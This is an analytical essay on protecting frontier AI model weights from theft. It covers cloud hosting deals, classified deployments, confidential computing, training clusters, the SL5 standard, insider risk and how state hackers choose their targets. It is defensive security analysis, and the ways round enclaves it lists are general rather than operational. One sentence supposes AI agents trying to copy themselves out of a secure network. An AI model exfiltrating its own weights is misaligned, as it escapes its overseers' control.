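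In April 2026, Microsoft's platform, Foundry, still ran Claude on machines that Anthropic hosted, according to a question that a customer, Sondre (2026), posted on Microsoft's help forum. Anthropic has since added a version that runs on Microsoft's own cloud, Azure, with Anthropic still operating the model (*Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*).

| How the customer buys Claude | Who operates the model | Do the weights leave Anthropic's control? |
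|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | Yes |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | No more than in a direct sale |
| Google Cloud, managed by Google | Google | Yes |
| Google Cloud, managed by Anthropic | Anthropic, on Google's cloud | Partly, since Google has the machines |
| Foundry, hosted on Azure | Anthropic, on Microsoft's cloud | Partly, since Microsoft has the machines |
| Foundry, hosted by Anthropic | Anthropic | No more than in a direct sale |

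When Anthropic operates the model, its staff can log activity and control which programs run, but when the cloud company operates it, Anthropic depends largely on that company's assurances. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka doubted that Anthropic had cameras in its partners' data centres or tamper-proof records of who had touched the machines. He argued that even with both, Anthropic could hardly confirm that the cameras covered every machine holding its weights. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extends its ASL-3 protections to all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions. Clinton could not discuss particular partners, so outsiders can't check his claim.

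Resale can also hide customers' behaviour from the developer. Anthropic at first required Bedrock customers to share their Fable 5 traffic with it so that it could look for misuse. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, thought this destroyed Bedrock's main attraction, its neutrality between customers and model developers (InfoQ, 2026). AWS's *Data retention* now labels such sharing a legacy mode and describes another mode in which AWS employees review the traffic and pass none of it to the developer. A developer may then have to rely on the host to notice misuse of its model.

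### Classified networks and customers' own buildings

A network with no internet connection can't send questions to a developer's ordinary servers, so it must hold its own copy of the weights. In May 2025, an OpenAI representative and armed guards took the weights of the company's o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases (Keating, 2026, *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, quoted in van der Weij, *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*). The laboratory runs the model on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network that it shares with other nuclear weapons laboratories (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). OpenAI's security team can't monitor that machine from outside, but the laboratory has long experience of guarding secrets that foreign states want.

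OpenAI described a different arrangement for the Pentagon in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Its models run only in a classified cloud. OpenAI operates and updates the safety software around them, and some of its engineers have clearances to work on the system. OpenAI does not say who operates the cloud or holds the weights. The agreement rules out running the models on edge devices, which are computers in the field, such as those aboard a drone. OpenAI says this is to keep its models out of autonomous weapons, but it also avoids creating copies that an enemy could capture.

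A government deployment can remain a security risk after the customer leaves. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon was about to switch its classified work to other models. After such a switch, someone has to delete the old weights, including any backups, from machines that the developer can't search. Until that happens, the weights could be stolen from a deployment that no longer earns the developer anything.

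Some on-premises installations divide control differently. According to an unsigned analysis of Google's infrastructure, *Executive Summary*, customers can have Google's Gemini Flash models installed in their own buildings, on hardware that Google supplies and operates. If so, the customer controls who can enter the building, while Google's staff still control the software.

A government's demand for local control doesn't always put a frontier model's weights at risk, because some deployments use open-weight models, which anyone can already download. *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a product that lets US agencies train Nvidia's open models on isolated machines and keep the resulting weights. The agency may then have secret weights to protect, but Nvidia doesn't. Amazon is taking a similar approach in its European Sovereign Cloud, which it markets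 to customers who want European control of their data. *AWS Sovereign Cloud* (Fröhlich and Söldner) lists one of Amazon's own models and open-weight models from Mistral and OpenAI as additions to the service.

National data centre programmes could put copies of a developer's weights in other countries. Jang, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, describes a US policy of encouraging data centres in partner countries, run by American cloud companies, and warns that local employees, data centre operators and the host state could all threaten the weights there. OpenAI's Stargate UAE project, announced in 2025, is a prominent example of a frontier developer planning a data centre abroad. Such a site can store users' data without holding any weights, but it needs a copy of the model to answer their questions locally. The developer can limit the damage from a theft by installing an older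 or smaller model.

### The arithmetic of exposure points

The earlier formula for separate routes to the weights also covers exposure points. If thieves breach each of m exposure points with probability q in a year, the chance of losing at least one copy is

1 − (1 − q)^m

A thief needs only one copy of the model, because all the copies are identical. If each exposure point independently has a 1% chance of being breached, the chance that at least one is breached is 1% for one point, 6.8% for seven and 24% for 27.

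Real hosts differ in quality, so the formula needs a separate q for each. The figures below are invented.

| Host | Chance of a breach in a year |
|---|---|
| Developer's own servers | 0.5% |
| First large cloud | 0.3% |
| Second large cloud | 0.3% |
| Classified government network | 0.2% |
| Partner's data centre abroad | 5% |

The chance of at least one loss is

1 − 0.995 × 0.997 × 0.997 × 0.998 × 0.95 ≈ 6.2%

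Leaving out the partner's data centre reduces this to 1.3%. Leaving out both large clouds reduces it only to 5.7%, and even perfect security at the four hosts other than the partner's data centre would leave 5%. The developer should therefore care much more about its worst host than about the number of hosts. Jang likewise argues that a model is only as secure as the weakest of its chips and data centres.

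The formula also assumes that breaches are independent, which is doubtful when hosts use the same chips and software. Suppose seven hosts each have a 1% yearly chance of a breach, and half of that risk comes from a flaw that would expose all seven at once. The chance of losing the weights is then about 3.9%, compared with 6.8% if the risks were independent. If all of the risk came from the shared flaw, the chance would be 1% however many hosts there were.

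For a given q, shared flaws mean that extra hosts add less risk than the formula suggests, but also that cutting hosts removes less. This probably applies to the seven AWS regions that can process Claude requests locally. They are in five countries, but one company runs them with much the same software, so treating them as seven independent risks would exaggerate the danger.

However, a thief can exploit some shared flaws only with physical access to the machine. Every extra site helps such a thief, who can choose the data centre with the most careless guards or the most easily bribed technician.

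### Running encrypted weights on someone else's machine

A host can store encrypted weights without being able to use them. But methods for calculating directly on encrypted data are still too slow for large models, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), so the host's machines have to decrypt the weights to run the model.

Confidential computing confines the decrypted weights to an enclave, a part of the machine that the hardware isolates from everything else. Even the machine's own operating system can't read the enclave's memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how the weights get there:

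1. The host starts an approved program in the enclave and copies in the encrypted weights.
2. The hardware measures the program and signs a statement of what is running. This is called attestation.
3. The enclave sends the statement to a key server, along with a temporary encryption key of its own.
4. The key server checks the statement. If the program is the approved one, the server sends back the key to the weights, encrypted so that only this enclave can open it.
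5. The enclave decrypts the weights and loads them onto the AI chips. Some chips, such as Nvidia's H100, can extend the protected area to their own memory.

Security depends heavily on where the key server is. The cloud company's own key service is the most convenient option, but the company could use it to decrypt the weights. So could an intruder who took over the developer's administrator account and changed the access policy. A developer-owned server removes that danger, but it is hard to build securely and has to communicate with the enclave over an outside network. A third option is to generate the key inside the enclave and never let it leave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that RAND's advice for SL4 and SL5 effectively requires this third option.

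Confidential computing could reduce the risk of theft substantially. Suppose ten hosts hold the weights, each has a 2% chance per year of an intruder taking over the relevant machines, and half of those intruders manage to copy the weights. The yearly chance of at least one theft is 9.6%. If confidential computing lets only one intruder in 20 succeed, the chance falls to 1%. It helps most when there are many hosts, so it weakens the link between a developer's growth and its risk.

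But the enclaves at all ten hosts may depend on the same hardware. If someone discovers a way to break it, much of the protection disappears everywhere at once. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list several other ways round it:

- A thief with physical access might read the machine's memory, for example by chilling the memory chips so that they keep their contents after the power goes off.
- A supplier could deliver hardware or software that someone has already tampered with.
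- An intruder in the system that builds the enclave program could insert code that leaks the weights.
- If the key server still trusts an old enclave program with a known flaw, an attacker can run that program and exploit the flaw.
- A thief can steal the encrypted file and wait until the key leaks or the encryption becomes breakable.

Confidential computing also does not protect copies outside the enclave, such as a carelessly made backup or the original file from training. It shifts much of the trust from the host's employees to the chip maker and the people who write and approve the enclave program. Those people may include the developer's own engineers, so the risk from staff who can change sensitive systems remains.

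The public has only partial information about how far cloud companies have put this into practice. Habryka thought in late 2025 that most of the measures in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper were not yet standard in data centres. That December, AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* described a new system for running models on Bedrock. AWS employees cannot log in to the system's machines, all software updates need a verified signature, and the services that handle weights use attestation. These protections are substantial, but AWS does not explain in the article who holds the keys to the weights or whether the model's developer can check the attestations for itself.

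### Is a large cloud a safer host?

The case against partners is that they bring in more people, and governments with legal power over those people. Suppose 200 employees of the developer can change the systems that hold its weights, and three cloud partners have 100 such employees each. At the illustrative rate of 1 in 10,000 used earlier, the yearly chance of at least one compromised insider rises from 2% to 4.9%. The developer doesn't vet the extra 300 people and can't dismiss them. A foreign government could also order a local data centre operator to cooperate, and the developer couldn't prevent that by screening people.

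Partners may also be competitors, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop their own AI models. Habryka guessed a 6% chance that at least one of the three would consider it worth trying to steal a competitor's weights within a year. Anthropic's Karnofsky doubted that these companies have teams for stealing from partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft while AI was about as capable as it was then. Karnofsky's view seems more plausible for now, because a cloud company caught stealing from one customer would give all the others a reason to leave. But the weights become more valuable as models improve, and neither man offered evidence of how executives would weigh that value against the risk of losing customers.

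However, a large cloud company has more experience of running secure data centres than any AI developer. AWS (2026) cites a 2023 outside review of its server security and a 2026 mathematical proof that its new software isolates customers' virtual machines from one another. Few developers could afford comparable work, though the proof covers only one component of the service and AWS has an interest in advertising it.

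A more secure host lowers the risk of theft only if it replaces a less secure one. Suppose that thieves have a 2% yearly chance of breaching the developer's own servers and a 0.3% chance of breaching a cloud company's. If the developer keeps its servers and also sells through the cloud, its risk rises to 2.3%. If it moves every copy to the cloud, the risk falls to 0.3%. Resale normally adds a host, so it still adds risk, though the cloud company's better security keeps the increase small. The increase is smaller still if the developer already keeps its weights with the same company because it rents machines there for training.

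### Do small developers avoid these copies?

The number of hosts depends more on the kinds of customers a developer has than on how many. Serving ten times as many customers on Bedrock would take more machines, but no new cloud company. A first customer with a classified network would add a new host. Large developers are more likely to have customers of every kind. However, Google, the largest company of these, can sell Gemini through its own cloud and doesn't need an outside reseller.

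Small developers don't always keep their weights to themselves either. Poolside, a start-up that makes AI models for programming, lets customers run its models on their own computing clusters. Customers can also install a model from Writer, another small developer, in their private networks on Google's cloud, according to C# Corner's *Google Cloud Expands Vertex AI with Self-Deployable Proprietary Models in Your VPC*. A company with little reputation may have to offer this to win cautious customers. If 40 customers each had a copy, and each copy had a 1% yearly chance of theft, the chance of losing at least one in a year would be 33%. The true rate per copy may be much lower, because these companies' models are less attractive to thieves than the best ones from OpenAI or Anthropic.

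A small frontier developer with no outside customers avoids all of these exposures, but it may lose that advantage once it starts to sell. Suppose a government offers $20 million a year for a model on its own network. Refusing would mean forgoing a 0.1% increase in revenue for a developer with $20 billion a year, but a 40% increase for one with $50 million. The small developer could still sell only through its own servers, or through an arrangement like Claude Platform on AWS, if its investors would accept losing customers who insist on having a copy.

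## Does training at the frontier force a large attack surface on any developer?

A developer with no customers still has to train its models, and at the frontier that takes a cluster of chips far too big for a small team's office. If 50 researchers rented one, they would have few insiders of their own, but they would also rely on the cluster's electricians, technicians, network engineers, chip suppliers and landlord. Whether the team would be much safer than a company of 5,000 depends on what those outsiders can access.

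### What a training run exposes

During training, software splits the weights across many chips. Each chip holds a slice, works on part of the training data and exchanges corrections to the weights with the others. Two terabytes of weights would fill 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and training needs several times as much memory for its working data. A cluster of 200,000 chips may hold hundreds of complete copies of the weights at once.

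These copies share a network and control software, so they are not hundreds of independent exposure points. A technician who steals one chip gets at most a small slice of the model. An intruder who controls the software that assigns work to the chips can collect all the slices, so administrative access is usually more dangerous than physical access.

Large training runs also break down often, so developers regularly save the weights and restart from the latest copy, called a checkpoint. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on Meta's cluster of about 16,000 chips, mostly from hardware faults. If a run on 220,000 chips failed at the same rate per chip, it would be interrupted about every 14 minutes.

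A developer that saves a checkpoint every hour for 90 days makes 2,160 of them. Any checkpoint from the last week of training would be nearly as useful to a thief as the finished model. But the developer can delete most of them as it goes, and if it keeps only the latest three and one from each week, it never has more than about 16. The number depends on the length of the run and the deletion policy, and hardly on how many people the developer employs.

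Headcount matters more after a checkpoint is saved, because a developer with 2,000 researchers makes more test copies and has more laptops to check than one with 50. In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected developers to confine them to data centres.

If one site can't supply enough power for a training run, the developer has to link several. The corrections that chips exchange can be as large as the model itself, so links with enough capacity for training can also carry the weights out quickly. This makes the limits on outbound data described earlier much harder to apply.

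The site also needs people to build and repair it. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that about 1,500 people were building OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, and that it would need about 100 permanent staff. Builders leave before any model weights arrive, but one of them could hide a listening device or a cable tap.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that, besides attempting theft, attackers might also sabotage a training run or exploit the firmware, the low-level software built into hardware. A 50-person team would have to defend against these attacks too.

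### Anthropic's capacity agreements

Anthropic shows how far a large developer can spread. Its main agreements in 2026 were:

| Supplier | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Up to 5 gigawatts, with nearly 1 gigawatt due by the end of 2026 |
| Google and Broadcom | 5 gigawatts of Google's TPU chips |
| SpaceX | All of the Colossus 1 data centre and some of Colossus II |
| Anthropic Direct | Data centres leased from other partners, for $125.2 billion over five years |

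Anthropic says it uses more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude. The Google figure comes from Askayo's *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift*, a summary of the company's announcements. Colossus 1, in Memphis, has over 220,000 Nvidia chips and more than 300 megawatts of power, according to Quartz (2026).

Anthropic's total capacity was on course to grow from 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 to 5 in 2026 and over 15 in 2028, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Five gigawatts is the capacity of about 16 sites the size of Colossus 1.

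Anthropic doesn't publish which sites hold the weights of its best model, and some may not hold them. But *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports, based on the company's stock market filing, that it has built software that moves work between suppliers and between four families of chips. This lowers costs and makes Anthropic less dependent on any one supplier. It probably also increases the attack surface, because the weights have to be available wherever the work goes, and each family of chips needs some of its own code to run the model.

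SpaceX says in a filing quoted by Willison (2026) that it is training its own model, Grok 5, at Colossus II, so Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX has it renting space beside a competitor. Either party can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. Anthropic would have to move its work in that time and make sure that no copy of its weights stayed behind.

Much of this spread comes from selling models rather than training them. Parekh quotes The Information's view that every server Anthropic switches on sooner to run its products could be extremely profitable. A team of 50 with no products might need only one site like Colossus 1 for a few months. That would still be a very large facility, but the team would not need the other 15.

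### Owning, renting or sharing a site

A developer can own its data centre, rent a whole site or share a cloud with other customers.

| | Owned site | Whole site, rented | Shared cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs the technicians | The developer | Usually the landlord | The cloud company |
| Who administers the machines | The developer | Either, depending on the lease | Mostly the cloud company |
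| Other customers' work nearby | None | None | Usually |
| Who can rebuild or add shielding | The developer | The landlord, or the developer with its consent | The cloud company |

Owning its data centre gives a developer the most control, but it also makes a small company larger. If a team of 50 hires 100 technicians and guards, two-thirds of its staff work at the data centre. The developer can choose and vet them, which a tenant generally can't, but it now has the vetting and monitoring problems that a small team was supposed to avoid.

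Despite its size, Anthropic owns very little and still depends on landlords. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, while the leases it had signed but not yet begun came to about $321.4 billion, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

The Anthropic Direct sites will be closer to dedicated buildings than to a shared cloud. In June, St Louis Star's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says* described plans for Anthropic to lease and operate its own data centres, with more than a dozen preliminary agreements. By October, Forlini reported that outside partners would provide the buildings and power and manage the sites. Macquarie and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC will own some of the new buildings, according to Dina (2026), *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone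 else pays for them*. Whoever manages a site decides which electricians and guards come in, but owning a building doesn't give an investor access to the computers in it.

For a team of 50, renting a whole site and administering the machines itself looks like the best compromise. No other tenants share the site, and the landlord's staff have physical access but no passwords. The administration may be manageable, since Meta's engineers had to intervene substantially by hand only three times in those 54 days, and software handled the other interruptions. However, 50 people may make mistakes that an experienced cloud company wouldn't.

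### What the SL5 Standard requires

The preliminary SL5 Standard is the most detailed public description of how a developer might protect a training site from the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it mainly for a developer close to automating AI research, whose models would increasingly be more valuable for its own research than as products to sell. The standard focuses on measures that take years to prepare, so that developers could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

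All SL5 work takes place on a network with no outside connections. The systems that need direct access to the weights are in "weight enclaves" within that network, and each enclave is inside a single building. Only tested and signed code can run there, and hardware limits how fast data can leave. Researchers can't write and run code interactively inside an enclave, so they try out ideas elsewhere on the network, where the rules are looser.

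The building has to follow the rules that US intelligence agencies use for rooms where people handle the most sensitive secrets. It needs alarms, shielding against radio signals, entrances with two interlocking doors, and walls, floors and ceilings without gaps. It cannot have windows or wireless devices. Racks that process protected models need further shielding, because a computer's electrical emissions can reveal what it is doing.

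The draft also requires AI chips to keep their memory closed to the host computer, encrypt what they send to other chips, and resist physical tampering. Current chips fall short of these requirements. For example, the isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends partly on the host's processor, and commercial designs don't cover physical attacks.

These requirements grow with different things:

| Requirement | Grows mostly with |
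|---|---|
| Sealed rooms, alarms, interlocking doors | Floor area and number of sites |
| Shielded racks, tamper-resistant chips | Number of chips |
| Encryption devices on links between sites | Number of links |
| Escorts and two-person crews | Hours of work inside secure areas |
| Testing and signing code | Amount of software that touches the weights |
| Screening outside data for hidden attacks | Amount of data |
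| Vetting, repeat screening and monitoring | Staff with access, including the landlord's |
| Persuading chip makers to add features | Hardly anything |

A small team can most easily reduce the number of links between its sites. The draft requires at least two encryption devices, from different suppliers, on every such link. Twelve sites that all connect directly to one another have 66 links and need at least 132 devices, while a single site needs none.

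The rules for enclaves favour a single site even more strongly, because no network may connect one enclave directly to another. Transfers too large for the outbound limit must be carried on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may make training across several sites infeasible, and they list it as an open question. They speculate that carrying updates between sites once a day could be a way round it. A developer with 5 gigawatts spread over many sites might therefore be able to use only its largest site for a single SL5 training run, giving it no more capacity for that run than a small rival with one site of the same size.

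The small team would have less influence over chip makers, who have to design these features before they begin manufacturing. A company that uses a million chips can press for such features more effectively than one that rents 50,000. But once a chip maker has added a feature for its largest customers, smaller customers can usually buy the same chip.

### Who may enter the secure areas

The workforce rules depend on both the site and the developer. People in the draft's top tier of vetting may enter the secure areas without an escort, but everyone else must be escorted continuously. Two authorised people must be present at all times.

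Suppose that repairs at a large site require ten two-person crews on duty day and night, or 20 people at any moment. A week has 168 hours and each person works 40, so the site needs about 84 people in the top tier, before allowing for holidays and sickness. A developer with 50 employees would need as many of these people as one with 5,000 employees and the same cluster.

The same rules apply to researchers, because anyone using the SL5 network must be inside a secure area. Read literally, the March 2026 draft requires each researcher to pass the strictest vetting or work under escort. Including the 84 site staff, a developer with 2,000 researchers would have to rescreen 2,084 people every 13 months, or about 160 a month. A team of 50 researchers with the same number of site staff would have to rescreen 134, or about ten a month. Site staff would make up 63% of the small team's list and 4%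 of the large developer's.

A later version may be less demanding. SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* refers to people with unescorted access to weight enclaves, a group that could exclude many researchers. It also lets developers choose between the private tiers and a formal partnership with the government. The partnership would give the strongest assurance but may need new legal authority.

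Location is another difficulty because, as Thiergart said in her talk, hardly any frontier engineers want to move to the desert to work beside a data centre. The draft therefore allows secure offices in cities such as San Francisco, connected to the site by encrypted links. An office for 50 people could be one sealed floor, while one for 2,000 would be a large building without windows. A founder might also persuade 50 people to move, though those who refused would be harder to replace.

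### Small teams with large clusters

No team of 50 is publicly known to have trained a frontier model and kept its weights secret. The closest cases each meet only some of these conditions.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 Nvidia chips in about two months, according to its technical report, which credits roughly 200 people. V3 was competitive with leading American models of the time, so a company with a few hundred staff could get close to the frontier on a cluster less than 1% of the size of Colossus 1. But DeepSeek published V3's weights, so we can learn little from this case about protecting weights. The best models of 2026 also probably need much more computing power.

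Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, is closer to the imagined team. Reuters reported in September 2024 that it had ten employees and had raised $1 billion. In 2025 Google agreed to supply it with TPU chips, so even a tiny, secretive company relied on a competitor's cloud. The company had not released a model by November 2025, and outsiders can't tell how close it was to the frontier.

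Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that month that Safe Superintelligence had raised $3 billion. He argued that larger rivals had less of an advantage in research than their budgets suggested, because much of their computing power served customers and they needed engineers and sales staff for their products. If he is right, a company that doesn't sell products can do serious research with fewer staff and fewer copies of its weights. But he was defending his own company's strategy, and the company had not yet produced a model that would test the claim.

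Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, announced itself in February 2025 with about 30 people. That October it launched a service that let customers adapt open-weight models. Anyone can download those models, so their weights need no protection from theft. But within its first year the company was running a public service and holding customers' data, which gave it some of the exposure that a pure research team avoids.

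### Training without serving

A developer that trains models but doesn't serve customers can keep its weights at the training site, with perhaps one encrypted backup elsewhere. It needs no copies near customers and no outbound bandwidth for answering them. The SL5 draft's limit on outbound data works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. The network it describes has no publicly accessible parts, and Thiergart asked in her talk whether a developer could continue to run models for others at SL5.

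The developer would still run the model for its own research, but those queries could stay inside the secure network. AI agents would also work inside that network, and any that tried to copy themselves out would face the same physical limit as a human thief.

Large developers could adopt the same separation. Anthropic or OpenAI could train its most valuable model at one isolated site and sell only older or smaller models from other sites. The company would lose revenue by doing so, while a team that never planned to sell its model would not. Still, because large developers have this option, their exposure partly reflects a choice about what to sell.

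### How much a team of 50 could change

The earlier example counted a large developer's insiders by how likely each was to get a copy of the weights out. The table below repeats those invented figures and adds a team of 50 with the same cluster. It also assumes that 40 of the people who can change the systems work for the host.

| Group | Chance of getting a copy out | Large developer: people | Weighted | Team of 50: people | Weighted |
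|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can read the weights | 80% | 50 | 40 | 10 | 8 |
| Can use systems that process them | 2% | 2,000 | 40 | 30 | 0.6 |
| Developer's staff who can change the systems | 40% | 110 | 44 | 10 | 4 |
| Host's staff who can change the systems | 40% | 40 | 16 | 40 | 16 |
| Physical access | 5% | 400 | 20 | 400 | 20 |
| Total | | 2,600 | 160 | 490 | about 49 |

The team of 50 has about 30% of the large developer's risk, although it has only about 2% as many insiders of its own. The last two groups contribute 36 to each total, which is less than a quarter of the large developer's risk but almost three-quarters of the small team's. Halving the team to 25 people would only cut its total from 49 to about 42.

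Better controls at the site would therefore help the small team more. Suppose the host restricts its own engineers and installs more secure chips, so that a compromised host engineer has a 10% chance of getting a copy out and a compromised technician a 1% chance. The contribution from the site falls from 36 to 8. The large developer's total falls by about a sixth, to 132, while the small team's falls by more than half, to about 21.

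These figures leave out hackers, hidden devices and flaws in the chips. Those risks come largely with the cluster, so counting them would narrow the gap between the two developers. The figures also leave out the large developer's other sites, which would widen the gap.

A tenant can't install most of these controls alone, so a team of 50 would need a landlord that already had them or would add them. A recognised standard would make such a landlord easier to find and check. The agenda for a July 2026 workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency, included the SL5 Standard, a separate SL3 standard from RAND and a third framework from the government's own AI centre (NIST, 2026). NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), published the same month, was a first draft for public comment with only basic recommendations.

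## Are small frontier developers safer because state attackers notice them less?

A secure hosting provider helps a small team only when someone tries to steal its model. The team might also hope that nobody will try, because foreign intelligence services pay more attention to OpenAI and Google.

How much protection this gives depends on how attackers choose their targets. Let V be the value of a developer's secrets to the attacker, s the chance that an operation succeeds and C what it costs. The operation is worth launching if

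V × s > C

A small developer may have fewer secrets, which lowers V. But it may also have weaker defences, which raises s.

### A weaker target can be the better one

The values and chances of success in the table below are invented. The costs are RAND's budget limits of $10 million for an OC4 operation and $1 billion for an OC5 operation.

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Value of its secrets to the attacker | $2 billion | $1 billion |
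| Chance that an OC4 operation succeeds | 10% | 40% |
| Expected gain from OC4, minus cost | $190 million | $390 million |
| Chance that an OC5 operation succeeds | 60% | 90% |
| Expected gain from OC5, minus cost | $200 million | −$100 million |

An attacker who can run one OC4 operation should target the small developer, even though its secrets are worth half as much. An attacker who can run one OC5 operation should target the large developer, because the small developer's secrets don't justify the expense. But this does little to protect the small developer if a much cheaper operation already has a 40% chance of success against it.

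At these prices, almost any frontier developer is worth an OC4 operation. If the secrets are worth $1 billion, a $10 million operation is worth the cost if it has more than a 1% chance of success. A small developer can avoid being targeted only if attackers have better uses for their people or don't know what it has.

Suppose an attacker launches an OC4 operation against every developer it knows to be worth attacking, and it certainly knows about the large one. The small developer's defences are four times as likely to fail as the large developer's, so the small developer is safer only if the attacker has less than a one in four chance of knowing about it.

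A small developer may also benefit if a state has already stolen a similar model from someone else. If the earlier theft cut the value of the small developer's secrets to $200 million, the expected gain from an OC4 operation would fall from $390 million to $70 million. The operation would still be worthwhile, but a lower priority.

### How many operations a state can spare

The most capable states run only a handful of OC5 operations, so a little-known developer has a good chance of not being targeted by one. But *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* repeats RAND's estimate that the top cyber-capable nations can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, which would be enough to target every serious AI developer, since there are far fewer than 100 of them.

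States also use OC4 operations against governments, armies and telephone networks. Suppose one state sets aside ten a year for AI, and 15 developers are worth attacking. If it chose ten developers at random each year, a given developer would have about a 4% chance of escaping attack for three years. If it always chose the ten most attractive, the other five would never face an attack from that state. But the state would need only five more operations a year to reach them, and other states may rank the developers differently.

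The number of operations aimed at AI could also rise. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* argued in 2024 that China did not yet take advanced AI seriously enough to make its most extreme efforts, but predicted that it would eventually devote billions of dollars and thousands of people to infiltrating American AI projects. This is a forecast, but it gives small developers reason not to assume that OC5 operations will always target others. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* cites the security company CrowdStrike's finding that China-related hacking activity rose 150% in 2024. That figure covers many industries, so it is evidence of growing capacity, not of a particular interest in AI.

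### What indictments show about target selection

States don't always need an OC4 operation. In 2020, US prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers, Li Xiaoyu and Dong Jiazhi, with attacking hundreds of companies, governments and activists over more than ten years. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged*, they worked partly for themselves and partly for China's Ministry of State Security. If "hundreds" means at least 200, they averaged roughly 20 or more victims a year. Between them, they could have spent at most about five weeks of one person's work on each victim, which is roughly an OC2 level of effort.

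Prosecutors say the two men mostly got in through publicly known software flaws, some so new that many users had not yet installed the fix. They also looked for applications with insecure default settings. Hackers who work this way can scan the internet for a flaw, break in wherever they find it and learn afterwards what the victim has. Installing updates promptly helps against this method, but keeping quiet about a valuable model doesn't.

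The pair also pursued particular kinds of technology, probing the networks of companies working on COVID-19 vaccines, tests and treatments. One of the 25 known cases in the court documents involved a British firm doing AI and cancer research, whose network the pair allegedly breached in April 2020, according to KentOnline. Prosecutors did not name the firm, so we can't tell whether it was small.

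A second indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment*, describes a market in stolen data. i-Soon, a Chinese contractor that at times had more than 100 employees, sold its services to at least 43 bureaus of China's security and police ministries. It charged the equivalent of about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox. It carried out some hacks at a ministry's request, but made others on its own initiative and then looked for a buyer. In one case it offered the ministries access to email accounts at a large American religious organisation, and at least one government customer responded with further interest and instructions.

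This market makes it harder for a small developer to escape attention. A contractor that thinks one of 43 bureaus might pay has reason to target the developer, even if no senior official knows about it or has put it on a list. If an inbox at a small AI developer had even a 1% chance of containing an insight worth $100 million, it would be worth $1 million to the buyer, far more than i-Soon's highest price.

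The i-Soon case is only indirect evidence about AI companies, because the victims in the indictment were mainly critics of the Chinese government, religious groups, news organisations and government agencies. Many of the victims were of obvious interest to the ministries, although a Justice Department official called the attacks "indiscriminate and reckless", according to CyberScoop. Both indictments are also allegations, and they cover only hackers whom investigators identified. The most careful state operations may choose targets differently.

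Ordinary defences helped stop some of the attacks. A former i-Soon employee sent deceptive emails to about 63 accounts at the Commerce Department and its trade agency. The attempt failed partly because the agency required a second proof of identity at login. i-Soon sold tools that could get round such checks in some cases. Still, a small developer can afford this kind of protection, which probably does more against simple attacks than a low profile does.

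### Government warnings to start-ups

Western intelligence agencies believe small technology companies are already targets. In October 2024 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued security advice for start-ups, according to ODNI's *Five Eyes Launch Shared Security Advice Campaign for Tech Startups* (2024). Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service MI5, said states such as China were working hard to steal start-ups' intellectual property, according to Quinn's *Five Eyes Launches Security Guidance for Tech Startups*.

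The advice also describes start-ups with poor security as attractive targets for state hackers, according to CPO Magazine, which supports the idea that weakness attracts attackers. The American version acknowledges that small companies with limited resources can't protect everything against every threat, MeriTalk reported. The agencies have good information about attacks, but they also want start-ups to take security seriously. Their public warnings don't show how often states attack small companies compared with large ones.

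Attackers can also use a small company as a way into a larger one. For example, information stolen from the data supplier Mercor helped outsiders find Anthropic's Mythos model, though the people involved were not known to be working for a state. A small frontier developer faces this risk if it supplies a larger company or has access to its systems. It can avoid most of the risk by having few such connections.

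### Can a frontier developer stay unnoticed?

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has tried harder than most to keep a low profile. When it had about 20 employees, it discouraged them from naming it on LinkedIn and had job candidates leave their phones in a container that blocks radio signals. The Wall Street Journal reported these practices in *This Scientist Left OpenAI Last Year*, as quoted by lennxa. The company had no logo and no sign at its Tel Aviv office, according to CTech.

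These practices can make some attacks harder. Recruiters who search LinkedIn for disgruntled staff will find fewer names, and a visitor's hacked phone can't record conversations in the office. But the practices didn't keep SSI itself secret. Investors had valued it at $32 billion by the time CTech described the missing logo.

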